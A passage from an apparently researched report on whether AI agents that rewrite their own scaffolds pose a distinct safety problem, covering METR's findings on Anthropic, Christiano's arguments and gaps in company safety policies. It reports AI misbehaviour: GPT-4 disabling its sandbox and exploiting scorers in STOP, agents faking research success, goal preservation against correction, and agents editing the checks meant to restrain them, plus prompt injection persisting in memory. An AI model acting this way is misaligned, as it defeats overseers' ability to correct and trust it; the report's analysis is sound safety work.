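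Reviewers may also be unable to keep up with the volume of AI-written code. Infobae's *Claude ya escribe el 90% del código de Anthropic* (2026) reports figures that Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, disclosed in its November 2026 prospectus for selling shares to the public. Claude wrote more than 90% of the contributions to the company's code in September, and the average volume of code per engineer per day was more than 45 times what it had been in 2024. Other AI systems can check much of that code, but then people depend on those systems. The claim that this observed growth will lead to a loss of control is a prediction, though Anthropic takes it seriously. It warned investors that it "may lose visibility across certain processes", as Zinner (2026) quotes the filing in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*.

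Steve Omohundro, in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), gave a reason to expect that a mistaken goal would survive repeated revision. Suppose a system has goal $U$ and considers a rewrite that would give it goal $V$. It has to judge the rewrite by the goal it has now, so it compares

$$E[U \mid \text{keep } U] \quad \text{with} \quad E[U \mid \text{adopt } V]$$

A successor that pursues $V$ will usually achieve less of $U$, so a system that pursues $U$ rejects the rewrite. If the coding agent's goal were to make tests pass, but its developer wanted it to fix bugs, the agent would have a reason to keep that goal through every revision and to resist correction. Schmidhuber's Gödel machine works the same way, because it uses its current utility function to evaluate every proposed rewrite, including a rewrite of the utility function.

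Omohundro's reasoning assumes a system that has a stable goal and can predict how a rewrite would affect that goal. The systems in the previous section need neither. They keep changes that raise a score chosen by people. Because people also put that score out of the system's reach, a badly chosen one can last through many revisions without any effort by the system to protect it. Transformer mentions early signs that models can hide their intentions or pursue goals other than the ones they were trained for. These signs make Omohundro's premise more plausible, but they do not show a system defending a goal through its own revisions.

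### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The most detailed evidence about speed comes from inside Anthropic. METR's staff worked with the company's internal data from 12 August to 29 October 2026 and published their findings on 5 November. METR takes no payment for such work, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, although AI companies give it free use of their models.

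The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes METR's account of how it investigated whether Anthropic's models were improving faster than before, how much of any change was due to AI, and whether some bottleneck would prevent further acceleration. The researchers examined benchmark scores for unreleased models, data on training compute and algorithmic efficiency, staff numbers, internal surveys and spending on AI agents. They also interviewed about 15 key staff.

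Their main measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks into one number. Since October 2025 this index had risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). That figure compares rates of improvement on one scale, so it does not mean that the models became twice as capable.

METR judged overall that by October 2026 Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised by a true figure of 1.3 or 3 times. Anthropic's own document on its Haiku 5.5 model had given a figure of 1.7. METR's estimate relies partly on unreleased models, and Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's explanation that its estimate was higher because it included these newer models.

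METR attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to the use of AI, again with great uncertainty. On a simple reading, if Anthropic's pace had doubled, it would have risen by only about 20% without AI. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. It thought that causes other than AI had probably played a large part in late 2025, when the acceleration began.

Anthropic's employees reported much larger effects. In informal polls, those with access to the most capable internal model estimated, on average, that it made them about 12 times as productive, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR treated these answers as very weak evidence. It had already criticized Anthropic's use of a similar survey in its review of the company's February risk report, citing the small sample and the framing of the questions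 (METR, 2026).

Even if the employees were right, a twelvefold gain for individuals could mean a doubling for the company. If 55% of the work went 12 times as fast and the rest did not change, all of the work together would take half as long. This is consistent with METR's interviews, in which staff said that AI mostly assisted people and made few fully autonomous contributions. But METR saw signs that autonomous work would soon matter more.

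METR also looked for limits on algorithms, data and compute that might stop progress in the next 12 months. It found no significant ones, but it was not confident in this result, and its view of the bottlenecks had changed several times during the assessment. The finding matters for the growth model because compute limits and harder problems are the main reasons to expect a low $r$.

The estimate could be wrong in either direction. Infobae lists two of METR's reasons why it might be too high: the index covers tasks that are easy to check, and progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make later progress look faster by comparison. METR's summary, reprinted in uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, also gives reasons why it might be too low: some growth rates had recently risen again, and the index had at times understated the models'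 real-world effects.

Outsiders cannot check most of this. METR gave Anthropic a full report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR considered most informative. METR could publish its conclusions and disclose that they depended on the missing material, but it acknowledged that the public would have to trust its judgement more than is ideal. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the cuts on the grounds that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster. His reason is consistent with a concern for safety, but withholding the details also protects a company that was about to sell shares.

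All of these figures describe a whole laboratory. Anthropic's staff used AI to write code, design experiments and train new models, so the acceleration results from changes to scaffolds and weights, human decisions and money. METR's published findings do not isolate an agent that edits only its scaffold, so the doubling would be a poor guide to how fast such an agent could improve.

### Anthropic's own threshold

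Anthropic had already decided what rate of acceleration would call for extra precautions. Its safety policy, the Responsible Scaling Policy, contains a threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. As Zinner explains, one way to meet it is to build a model that could replace all of the company's research staff at a competitive cost. The other concerns the pace of progress, and it requires that:

- the company observes or expects as much progress in one year as it would make in two years at the baseline rate;
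- automated research or engineering plausibly accounts for a substantial part of the doubling;
- the trend, if it continued, would be likely to bring still greater acceleration.

Anthropic changed its account of this threshold several times within about two weeks. In the original prospectus, filed on 26 October, it warned that it might notice a significant acceleration only after the fact. On 2 November it added that this had already happened, and that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 9 November, in the documentation for its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, it judged with some uncertainty that the model did not meet the threshold. The next day it stated that it had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models. The last two statements are compatible because the first is about a single model and the second is about where the company's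 research is heading.

The determination is therefore a forecast. Anthropic did not specify which future models it had in mind, how much acceleration it expected or when, and it redacted forecasts for future models from METR's report. There is still good reason to act on forecasts, because benchmark scores show faster progress only after the research behind it is complete, so a company that waits for them will always act late.

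METR's review of Anthropic's August risk report shows how hard it is to tell when such a threshold has been crossed. Anthropic had put the acceleration at less than a factor of 2. METR calculated from the unredacted report that Anthropic's figures implied a factor of 1.97, and thought the company might plausibly have crossed the threshold by 15 July. Most of the researchers involved at both organizations leaned towards thinking it had not.

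### Weak and strong recursion

Dean Ball, who works at OpenAI, accepts most of METR's evidence but disputes the conclusions people have drawn from it. Writing in a personal capacity on Hyperdimensional, he distinguishes two kinds of recursion. In weak recursion, a technology is an important input to making more and better versions of itself, as when ironworkers used iron tools to make better iron, or railways carried the materials for more railways. In strong recursion, a technology plans and builds its successor autonomously, which Ball thinks has never happened.

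Ball considers METR's report good evidence of weak recursion and almost no evidence of strong recursion. METR measured progress on well-specified tasks, and he suspects that people usually specified them, guided by goals that executives had set. METR's finding that AI mainly assists human researchers supports this suspicion.

The distinction weakens the argument about control more than the argument about speed. As long as people choose the goals and decide what to build, they have chances to notice and correct mistakes. Progress can still be very fast, and Ball himself expects that weak recursion could increase capabilities faster than ever before, with greater risks in cryptography, biology and chemistry. He supports outside evaluators inside AI companies and opposes handing the development of new models over to AI. He objects to banning the use of AI to improve AI, partly because developers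 also rely on AI for safety research and for monitoring other AI systems.

Ball also offers another explanation for the acceleration. METR excluded faster growth in training compute, but companies also use compute to run finished models, and AI agents that write code and analyse experiments use a lot of it. He notes that every leading developer has expanded this kind of compute enormously since METR's baseline period. Seb Krier of Google DeepMind and David Holtz of OpenAI were also sceptical. Ball summarizes the objections as a lack of rigour caused by the redactions, and spending on compute that was growing even faster than Anthropic's capabilities.

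This explanation is compatible with the claim that AI caused the acceleration, because running more AI agents is how AI contributes to research. But it affects whether the acceleration can sustain itself. Suppose research labour is $R = A \times C$, where $A$ is the quality of the software and $C$ is the compute available to run it. If $\phi = 0$ and $\lambda = 0.8$, $r$ is below 1, so software progress would slow if compute stayed fixed. But if $A$ and $C$ both double, the growth rate rises by about 52%. A company could therefore measure a clear acceleration that would fade once it stopped buying more compute. METR's doubling is consistent with $r$ above 1 but does not prove it.

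Salvaggio doubts that progress on benchmarks will carry over to research. Developers use reinforcement learning to train models on problems whose answers a program can check, so the models improve most at coding and mathematics. Benchmarks consist largely of the same kind of problem, but research also involves choosing a question and recognizing when an approach has failed.

As evidence, Ball cites a July 2026 experiment by Kirgis and colleagues. They gave AI agents research questions from papers that human researchers had submitted to a conference but not yet published, and asked those researchers to assess the results. The agents managed the engineering but did not respond well to feedback or abandon approaches that were clearly failing. This supports Ball's view that people still direct the important work. But the experiment covered only two papers, and Anthropic has since trained more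 capable models, so it is weak evidence of what agents will be unable to do.

Salvaggio also argues that a closed loop of similar agents will converge on the same ideas, much as a microphone near its own loudspeaker produces a howl. The Darwin Gödel Machine partly supports this, since it made almost no progress without its archive of varied agents. But the archive was itself part of an automated system, which suggests that designers can build in some of the variety he thinks is missing.

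### When two developers must each decide

If self-improvement may be dangerous, a developer could decide not to start, but its decision will depend on what it expects others to do. In a November 2026 analysis, the computer scientist Vincent Conitzer treats this as a game between two parties who must each decide whether to start. A simple example, with payoffs invented for this report, illustrates the difficulty.

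Suppose each developer gains 3 if both wait. If one starts alone and all goes well, it gains 4 and the other gains nothing. If both start and all goes well, each gains 2. Starting also risks a disaster, in which both developers lose 10 no matter who caused it. The table shows each developer's expected payoff.

| | 5% chance of disaster | 10% chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| Both wait | 3 each | 3 each |
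| One starts | 3.3 for the starter, −0.5 for the other | 2.6 for the starter, −1 for the other |
| Both start | 1.4 each | 0.8 each |

If the chance of disaster is 5%, each developer does better by starting, whatever the other does, so both start and end up worse off than if both had waited. If the chance is 10%, each does better by starting only if its rival starts. Both can then wait, but only if each trusts the other to do so. If one developer believes the chance is 5% and the other believes it is 10%, the first will start, which gives the second a reason to start too.

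Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, described a similar problem in an essay of 30 November, quoted in Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). He wrote that leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones. Anthropic nevertheless postponed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks to better protect the model's weights and improve its alignment, meaning how well its behaviour matches what its developers intend.

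Amodei also wants a law that would bind his competitors. According to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026), he proposes a wait of 60 to 90 days before a more capable model may help improve future models. Anthropic's own waiting period is 14 days. A law would let each American developer wait without trusting the others to do the same. It could not bind developers in China, so Amodei combines it with stricter export controls. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video startup Argil, objects that the plan depends entirely on a regulator whom nobody oversees, and that established companies would write the rules.

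The game also assumes that everyone knows when one party has started. Anthropic admitted that it recognized an earlier acceleration only afterwards, which suggests that a developer may not know this even about itself. Amodei's proposal partly avoids this problem by tying the wait to the completion of a more capable model, which is easy to identify. But such a rule would not stop an agent that kept rewriting its scaffold around an existing model, because no new model would be completed.

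## The case that changing only the scaffold is the milder form

This gap in Amodei's proposal matters less if changing a scaffold is less dangerous than changing weights. Several researchers have given reasons to think it is. People can read a scaffold's code and undo a bad edit. The model inside is still the one its developer tested, and it may limit how much any scaffold can achieve.

### The ethics statement of 2023

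Zelikman and colleagues ended their paper on the Self-Taught Optimizer with an ethics statement, which weighed the risks of studying self-improvement against the benefits. They gave three reasons for thinking that their own system posed little danger:

- STOP did not alter the language model, so it was not full recursive self-improvement.
- They did not believe that STOP's scaffolds were better than those that experts wrote by hand. If so, STOP gave people who wanted to misuse GPT-4 nothing that they could not already get.
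- STOP let researchers study problems such as reward hacking while these were still crude. When GPT-4 disabled the sandbox, for example, it did so in simple ways that were easy to detect. Zelikman and colleagues preferred to see such problems first in GPT-4, in a simplified setting, than in a more powerful model in real use.

They added that people may misjudge what a model can do if nobody tests it with a strong scaffold, which would make leaving scaffolds unstudied a risk too.

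The second reason no longer holds, because later systems have shown that we can't assume a scaffold written by an AI system is worse than one written by a person. Zhang and colleagues gave a hyperagent an existing human-designed program for grading olympiad mathematics and let it improve the program for 200 iterations. Accuracy on the full benchmark rose from 56.1% to 60.1%, although the average size of the grading errors barely changed. Their hyperagents also did somewhat better than a human-designed paper reviewer, though the difference was uncertain. In coding, the Darwin Gödel Machine only roughly matched the best open-source agent. These margins are modest, and experts might do better if they tried again.

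The first reason is true by definition, but it does not show that only full recursive self-improvement is dangerous. The third still holds for small experiments, but it is less reassuring when a company uses a self-rewriting agent for its daily work, because that is no longer a simplified setting.

### Christiano's argument

To support their statement, Zelikman and colleagues cited Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher whose organization, the Alignment Research Center, started the evaluation team that became METR. In July 2023 Christiano argued that researchers should share more information about what language model agents can do, even if this encouraged investment in AI. He argued this partly because he considered such agents an unusually safe way to build powerful AI.

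Christiano's argument compares training a larger model with reaching the same level of ability by building a better scaffold around a smaller one. In the scaffold, the model performs small tasks that people understand, and the parts exchange information in a form that people can read. Christiano expected this to let people see what the system was doing and why, and intervene between steps. He also expected that the agent would choose steps a person would approve of, so nobody would have to give it a measurable target of the kind that leads to reward hacking. The model could also be weaker, which he thought would make it less likely to behave well in training while secretly pursuing another goal.

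Christiano also worried that existing models could suddenly become much more capable. Companies were spending billions of dollars on larger models in 2023. If they spent only millions on scaffolds, and scaffolds mattered a great deal, a small extra investment in scaffolds could cause such a jump. Finding those gains early, while models were still fairly weak, would be safer.

Christiano guessed that if better scaffolds brought AI progress forward by one day now, later progress would slow by about half a day, because researchers would already have made the easy improvements. He thought a range from zero to 0.9 days was reasonable. He also guessed that a day of technical safety work would be worth about twice as much once AI systems were very powerful. With these figures, the half day of safety work gained later is worth as much as the day lost now. He was therefore ambivalent about speeding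 up work on scaffolds. He leaned towards thinking it beneficial, but advised against doing it for the sake of safety.

This argument concerns scaffolds that people design, and it is much weaker when an agent rewrites its own scaffold. Christiano thought hidden goals were less likely in systems whose parts communicated through interfaces designed by people than in systems shaped by optimization. A self-improving agent optimizes those interfaces. It also needs a score to decide which edits to keep, and that score is the kind of measurable target he hoped agents could do without.

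He thought at the time that agents might become about as useful as people before any serious reward hacking appeared. Within months, STOP produced programs that scored more than 1,000% accuracy because they returned their answers in a format the scoring formula could not handle. The error was harmless, but it occurred with a model far below human level.

One critic replied to Christiano that developers would get better agents by training models on whole tasks, and that the resulting agents would be hard to inspect. Christiano expected agents to keep working in steps that people could follow even then. Both predictions have held up in part. Developers train models extensively on coding problems, and coding agents still read files, make edits and run tests. But Christiano also favoured using scaffolds to get better results and then training the model on those results, which would turn a gain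 in the scaffold into a change in the weights.

### Readable code

Readability makes self-improvement safer only if people record every change, read it, and can tell from the text what the agent will do.

Zhang and colleagues met the first condition by logging and publishing every prompt, output, code change and test result. Their hyperagents' instructions also became more explicit as the agents improved. Early instructions were to act as a rigorous reviewer, while later ones set out stages with checklists and decision rules. One version included an instruction to reject borderline papers. A reader can see the bias in that instruction, but the same bias in the weights would be spread across an unknown number of parameters.

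However, reading this kind of text does not always reveal what an agent will do. The rules of Python determine what happens when the coding agent edits its loop, but the effect of editing its prompt depends on the weights, which nobody can read in the same way. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young (2026), in *Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents*, cite studies in which models changed their answers substantially after small changes in wording that kept the meaning the same. A reviewer could therefore understand every word of a new prompt and still fail to predict the agent's behaviour.

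The most obvious objection is that an agent can write code faster than people can read it. If an agent makes an edit every ten minutes and a careful review takes an hour, six people would have to be reviewing at all times to keep up. Zhang and colleagues themselves warn that self-modifying systems could evolve far more rapidly than people can audit them. Readable code would still help after an accident, because investigators could focus on the few edits that might have caused it, but this is less useful than catching a dangerous edit before it runs.

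### Reversible edits

Ren and colleagues argue in their survey that a bad prompt is easy to revert, while a fault absorbed into the weights is very hard to trace. They recommend keeping changes in the scaffold while feedback is unreliable, and training them into the model only once the new behaviour has proved stable. They also warn that this training can discard rare but important skills, such as ways of recovering from unusual errors.

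A developer can undo a weight change too, by loading a saved copy of the old model, but this removes everything that the training run changed, good and bad. In a scaffold, the developer can often find the one edit that caused the trouble and remove only that.

For example, one hyperagent's memory file recorded that accuracy on paper review had fallen from 61% in generation 64 to 52% in generation 66, which accepted 94% of all papers. The hyperagent attributed the fall to changes in generation 65 and rewrote the prompt with stricter criteria for rejection. Its diagnosis may have been wrong, but a person could check it by restoring the old prompt and running the tests again. That check becomes harder when later edits depend on the faulty one.

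Reversibility also requires a complete record that the agent cannot alter. *The Log is the Agent* (2026) argues that conventional agents keep no faithful record of changes to themselves and have no way to undo them. It proposes software that logs each change as an event, so a developer can replay a run as it was before the change. The paper does not build or test a self-improving agent, so it shows only that ordinary software does not guarantee reversibility and how a developer might provide it.

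Some weight changes are becoming easier to undo. In *Self-Upgrading Embodied Agents* (2026), an agent changes its weights through short programs that edit named groups of numbers. People can inspect each edit, compare it with others and remove it. Reading an edit does not show how it will affect behaviour, but that is also true of many prompts. Ren and colleagues' contrast therefore fits ordinary training better than it fits weight changes in general.

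A more serious problem is that the agent may act before anyone restores the old scaffold. Restoring it does not bring back a deleted file or cancel a payment, and Ren and colleagues list deletions and financial transactions among the risks of agents that operate computers. Being able to reverse an edit protects people only if the agent runs in a sandbox until someone has tested the edit, or if the agent isn't permitted to take irreversible actions.

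A fault can also persist after its cause is gone. In a prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in text that the agent will read, such as a web page. The effect normally ends with the task, but if the agent saves those instructions in its memory or builds them into a tool, they will influence later tasks. For this reason, Ren and colleagues consider the risks most severe when an agent can modify its own source code, although they regard scaffold changes as the easier kind to reverse. They recommend treating a self-improving agent as untrusted code and checking every change before it takes effect.

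### A model that has already passed its tests

Ren and colleagues say that any change to the weights invalidates earlier evidence about a model's safety, so developers must test the model again. This suggests that the old tests still apply when only the scaffold changes, which is true only if the model behaves equally well in scaffolds that its developer never tested. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young identify this condition as an unstated assumption of current training methods and call it "Training-Scaffold-generalization".

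There are good reasons to doubt it. Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues (2026), in *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone*, express an AI system's behaviour as

$$B = f(M, S, C)$$

where $M$ is the model's weights, $S$ the scaffold and $C$ the context in which people use it. They give the example of two medical assistants with identical weights. One answers a question about drug interactions immediately. The other has a scaffold that makes it ask about the patient's history, medicines and allergies first. A test of the model alone could not tell the two apart.

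The effect of a scaffold also varies between models. Vishwarupe and colleagues compared three models in four scaffolds, using 180 transcripts. One scaffold instructed the model to help users check its answers. This scaffold raised one model's score for doing so to the maximum and had no measurable effect on another's.

A much larger experiment supports both sides. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) tested six models on bias, truthfulness, unnecessary refusals and sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. It scored about 60,000 responses, some from the models alone and others from models in one of three scaffolds.

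| Scaffold | Average change in measured safety |
|---|---|
| ReAct, which alternates reasoning and actions | −0.8 points |
| Multi-agent, in which several model calls work together | −0.8 points |
| Map-reduce, which splits a question among several calls and combines the answers | −7.3 points |

The first two results suggest that many scaffolds make little difference on average, but the effects differ widely between models. On the sycophancy questions, map-reduce lowered Claude Opus 4.6's safety score by 16.8 points and raised Llama 4's by 18.8.

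Part of the map-reduce effect comes from the test itself, because the scaffold often removed the answer options from multiple-choice questions before passing them on. Gringras found that changing a question's format could alter its safety score by about 5 to 20 points even without a scaffold. The lower scores therefore do not prove that the models became less safe, but they show that a model's score without a scaffold may not predict its score in a new one.

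Experiments with agents raise more direct concerns. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young cite research in which models usually refused harmful requests in conversation but often carried out the same requests when the models were part of an agent. In another experiment they cite, standard safety training made a misaligned model behave well in conversation but not when it acted as an agent. They call this evidence preliminary.

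People wrote the scaffolds in all these experiments, whereas a self-improving agent edits its own and keeps the edits that raise its score. If unsafe behaviour raises the score, the agent will tend to accumulate it, even if a typical edit is harmless. In STOP, programs that ignored limits on the use of the model performed better when nobody enforced those limits, so the improver selected them. If the model is frozen, the developer can always return to the system it tested by restoring the old scaffold and memory, but the rewritten system may still be less safe.

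### A limit on the gains

Even if scaffold changes can be unsafe, they may not lead to runaway progress. *Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint* (2026) argues that present coding agents with frozen weights improve "like a bounded editor, not a runaway process". It reasons that the same model produces every scaffold and every answer, so rewriting the scaffold can improve results only up to a limit. The paper acknowledges that nobody has yet run the decisive experiment, and that the limit disappears if the scaffold is allowed to change the weights.

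Such a limit would make self-improvement safe only if it were also low. Christiano's concern about untapped capability suggests that it may be high, so an agent could become dangerous long before reaching it. The Darwin Gödel Machine more than doubled its score while using a frozen model, but it only roughly matched human-designed agents, so its result is weak evidence that experts had missed large gains.

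The limit also holds only until the model is replaced. When researchers put a newer model into the Darwin Gödel Machine's evolved scaffold, the score rose without any further edits.

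## The case that it is a safety problem of its own

Even if rewriting a scaffold is usually milder than changing weights, it may need its own safeguards, because companies designed the existing ones mainly for new models. *Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint* makes this argument about coding agents, even though it sees a limit to how much they can improve. An auditor who checks only whether the model has changed will miss anything an agent does before reaching that limit.

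The case for separate treatment has four premises:

- A new scaffold can make a system more capable without a training run.
- Developers mostly review safety when they train or release a model.
- Rewriting a scaffold requires only access to a model, so limits on training compute do not prevent it.
- The agent may be able to edit the checks that restrain it.

If the claims about capability and reviews are both true, a developer can follow every rule about training and still run a system that nobody has assessed. Cheap access would let many more people do the same, and if an agent could edit its own checks, changes to the system would be harder to notice.

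The gains of the Darwin Gödel Machine and its successors support the claim about capability. To see how such a gain can arise, suppose a project's tests all use one database. A correct patch sometimes fails because another test has altered the data, so the agent discards it. The agent then writes a script that runs each test in a clean environment. It can now recognize those patches as correct, and can do so in every later job if it keeps the script. *Audit the Scaffold* uses a script of this kind to illustrate how an agent's reachable set, meaning all the changes it could produce, might grow while its model stays frozen. An auditor who looked only for changes to the model would detect test-time training but not the script.

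### Why the scaffold may come first

How much this argument matters in practice depends on whether self-improvement will happen mainly through scaffolds. Weng (2026), who used to lead safety work at OpenAI, predicts in *Harness Engineering for Self-Improvement* that it will in the near term. She thinks recursive self-improvement is unlikely to start with a model directly rewriting its own weights. Instead, she expects engineers to replace hand-written rules in scaffolds with general methods for improving them. Mature scaffolds would then let agents carry out AI research, including research that leads to better models.

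Weng's main reason is that code can express every part of a scaffold. An agent that can edit code, not just prompts, can change how it uses tools, stores information and divides up work. She describes Meta-Harness, a system in which a coding agent designs new scaffolds for other agents. The coding agent can search files containing the source code, scores and records of earlier scaffolds, so it doesn't have to fit them all into one prompt. She concludes that a strong coding agent can explore the same designs as human engineers.

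Self-Harness, another system she describes, makes narrower changes. It groups an agent's failures by cause and has the same model propose small edits to address them. It then tests each edit on the tasks that revealed the weakness and on a separate set, and rejects any edit that lowers the score on either. Its developers ran it with three different models on Terminal-Bench-2, a test for agents that work through a computer's command line. Each model ended up with different instructions suited to its weaknesses, and all three solved more of the separate tasks.

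These systems support Weng's prediction that agents can improve scaffolds. There is less evidence for Weng's further prediction that better scaffolds will lead to automated AI research. Weng cites an experiment in which Trehan and Chopra gave agents a few basic tools and asked them to turn research ideas into papers. Human experts chose four ideas for the full process, and only one became a complete paper. The agents tended to declare success after failed experiments and to replace difficult methods with simpler ones. The scaffold was deliberately minimal, so the experiment doesn't show how much a better one would have helped.

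Weng also expects many scaffold improvements to eventually become part of the model's own behaviour, as some prompting tricks did, so the scaffold may be the main route to self-improvement for only a limited time. It could still be a fast route, since Ren and colleagues describe scaffold improvement as typically faster than updating the model. Some scaffold improvement also happens after release, and Chen and colleagues count systems that adapt their own harnesses during deployment as taking part in their own improvement.

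### From January to July

A rewrite of an agent's code could fall between two safety reviews. Suppose a company publishes a safety assessment of its coding agent on 15 January, when the agent solves 20% of a set of difficult tasks. On 1 March, the company starts an automated search for a better scaffold. Two weeks later, it begins using a version that solves 50%. The Darwin Gödel Machine made a gain of this size on SWE-bench in the same amount of time.

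The company publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, following the schedule in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). Each report describes the company's models and activities on a coverage date up to 30 days before publication.

| Date | What happens |
|---|---|
| 15 January | The company publishes its report, and the agent solves 20% of the tasks |
| 1 March | The search for a better scaffold begins |
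| 15 March | The new scaffold goes into use, and the agent solves 50% |
| 15 April | The next report appears if the company waits three months, with a coverage date of 16 March or later |
| 15 July | The next report appears if the company waits six months |

If the report comes out in April, the improved agent will have been running for a month before the public learns of any new assessment, compared with four months if it comes out in July. Four months is long enough for eight more two-week searches, though these may not each add another 30 points, because the easiest improvements usually come first. Even the April report would help only if the assessors tested the agent in its new scaffold.

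The company would not know whether its agent had become dangerous, because its January evidence is about a version it no longer uses. The timeline does not show that it has, since an agent could get better at fixing ordinary software problems without becoming much better at, say, breaking into computer systems.

### Cheap searches and editable checks

Training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, is a common basis for deciding which models need extra scrutiny. The EU's AI Act, for example, presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than $10^{25}$ operations. A scaffold search needs far less. The Mendel Gödel Machine's search on SWE-bench took about 96 hours on eight H100 processors, each of which can perform roughly $10^{15}$ operations per second. Even at full speed, that comes to

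$$8 \times 96 \times 3600 \times 10^{15} \approx 2.8 \times 10^{21}$$

operations, about one 3,600th of the EU threshold. These operations also ran a model instead of training one, so they would not count towards the threshold at all. The Darwin Gödel Machine cost about $22,000 to run on SWE-bench and relied on commercial models that other companies had trained, so even a small company could afford a similar search.

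Policies on computing power can still affect scaffold improvement indirectly. Running a model takes chips too, so export controls on chips slow down large searches as well as training. Limits on training also affect what models are available, and this matters because the Self-Taught Optimizer made scaffolds worse when it used a weak model. A company that sells access to its model can monitor customers and cut them off, but it can't do either to people who run an open-weight model on their own machines.

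Editable checks are a more distinctive feature of scaffolds. Training might teach a model to evade a check, but it does not remove the check. An agent that can edit its whole scaffold may be able to delete the code that logs its actions or limits its permissions. Weng compares a scaffold to an operating system, which controls what other programs on a computer may do, and worries that a program that can edit its operating system can break through the boundaries meant to contain it.

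OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) includes a similar concern. Under the heading "Undermining Safeguards", it lists a model's ability and tendency to sabotage the safeguards around it, for example by planting weaknesses in their code. If OpenAI finds this in a model with highly dangerous capabilities, it requires evidence that the safeguards would still work.

Developers can largely prevent this by keeping the checks where the agent cannot edit them. Weng recommends keeping the evaluator and permission controls outside the improvement loop, with separate tests, audits of the agent's records and human review of important decisions. She also describes AlphaEvolve, which uses frozen models to improve programs. Its coding agent can access the full code, but markers show which parts it may improve. Such markers help only if other software enforces them. The danger therefore depends on how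 developers build the system and whether agents tamper with the checks they can reach.

### What company policies cover

The claim about reviews is the easiest of the four premises to check, because many developers publish their rules. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* describes these policies as protocols for keeping the risks of advanced models at an acceptable level. METR introduced the idea in 2023, and twelve companies had published such a policy by the time METR compared them. *Audit the Scaffold* claims that, under current frameworks, developers test models with good scaffolds but schedule new assessments around training. The policies of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI only partly support this claim.

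Anthropic used to tie its reviews partly to training. From October 2024, it carried out a full assessment after a fourfold increase in effective compute, a measure that combines training compute with gains in efficiency. Six months of improvements made after a model's main training also called for one. Version 3.4 of the policy, in force since 8 July 2026, relies mainly on the calendar. Besides its regular Risk Reports, Anthropic publishes an analysis of an individual model in two situations:

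- It releases a model that is significantly more capable than those whose risks it has already analysed in public.
- It determines that a model in use inside the company could pose significantly greater risks, from automated research or serious misalignment, than any model it has publicly analysed. It then has 30 days to publish.

Neither of these depends on a training run, but both refer to a model, and the policy does not mention scaffolds. Suppose Anthropic has analysed an internal model, and a new scaffold then makes it much riskier. The 30-day rule could be read as applying, because it is about the risks the model could pose, or as not applying, because it compares the model with those already analysed, and this model is one of them.

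Anthropic's threshold for automated research is clearer, since doubling the pace of progress would meet it, and progress from better scaffolds could count towards that. But a single agent could improve a great deal without noticeably changing a whole company's pace.

Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) comes closest to what *Audit the Scaffold* describes. Google assesses a new frontier model before releasing it outside the company. For later versions, it considers whether the model has gained important new abilities and whether these could undermine Google's reasons for accepting the risk. It looks for such gains at the end of a post-training run (further training after the main run). Rewriting the scaffold without retraining the model involves no such run.

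However, Google tries to allow for better scaffolds in advance. Its evaluators aim to use "appropriate scaffolding" and extra computing power to estimate what people are likely to build with the model. They also set alert thresholds, meant to give warning that a model could reach a critical level of capability before the next assessment. If progress is too fast for this safety buffer, Google may test more often or move the thresholds. It also monitors models after release, which could reveal the effects of a new scaffold.

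OpenAI tests models before deployment and during development. Its April 2025 framework defines self-improvement as the ability of an AI system to accelerate AI research, including research that makes the system itself more capable. This is broad enough to cover systems that improve through their scaffolds. The framework sets two thresholds:

- A model reaches the High threshold if its effect is like giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career research engineer as an assistant, compared with how those researchers worked in 2024.
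- It reaches the Critical threshold if it amounts to a superhuman research scientist, or if it produces a new generation of models in a fifth of the time that took in 2024 and keeps up this pace for several months.

A better scaffold might help turn an existing model into a superhuman research scientist, but it could not by itself produce a new generation of models. An agent that improved only its scaffold would therefore not meet that part of the definition. If a model reached the Critical threshold, OpenAI would halt further development until it had specified adequate safeguards.

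OpenAI can also reach conclusions quickly when a test gives it reason to. Its *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out critical cyber capabilities in Astra, an unreleased model. OpenAI had reached this conclusion the night before, after a few days of internal evaluations. A company could respond just as fast to a new scaffold, but only if someone tested the scaffold.

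### European rules and the Beijing statement

Under European Commission guidelines on the AI Act, published in July 2025, a customer who modifies a model can take on the duties of a model provider. The rough test is whether the modification uses more than a third as much training compute as the original model did. Rewriting a scaffold uses no training compute, so it would not meet this test no matter how much the system improved. Other parts of the Act may still apply to the product the customer builds.

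The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, a voluntary way for providers to show that they comply with the Act, is broader. A company that signs the code's safety chapter must update its report on a model if it has reason to think that its case for accepting the risks no longer holds. The code lists further training and access to additional tools as examples of changes that could undermine that case. The same new scaffold could therefore require an updated report from the company that trained the model but not from a customer. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) published a separate framework explaining how its practices align with the code and with California's law on frontier AI.

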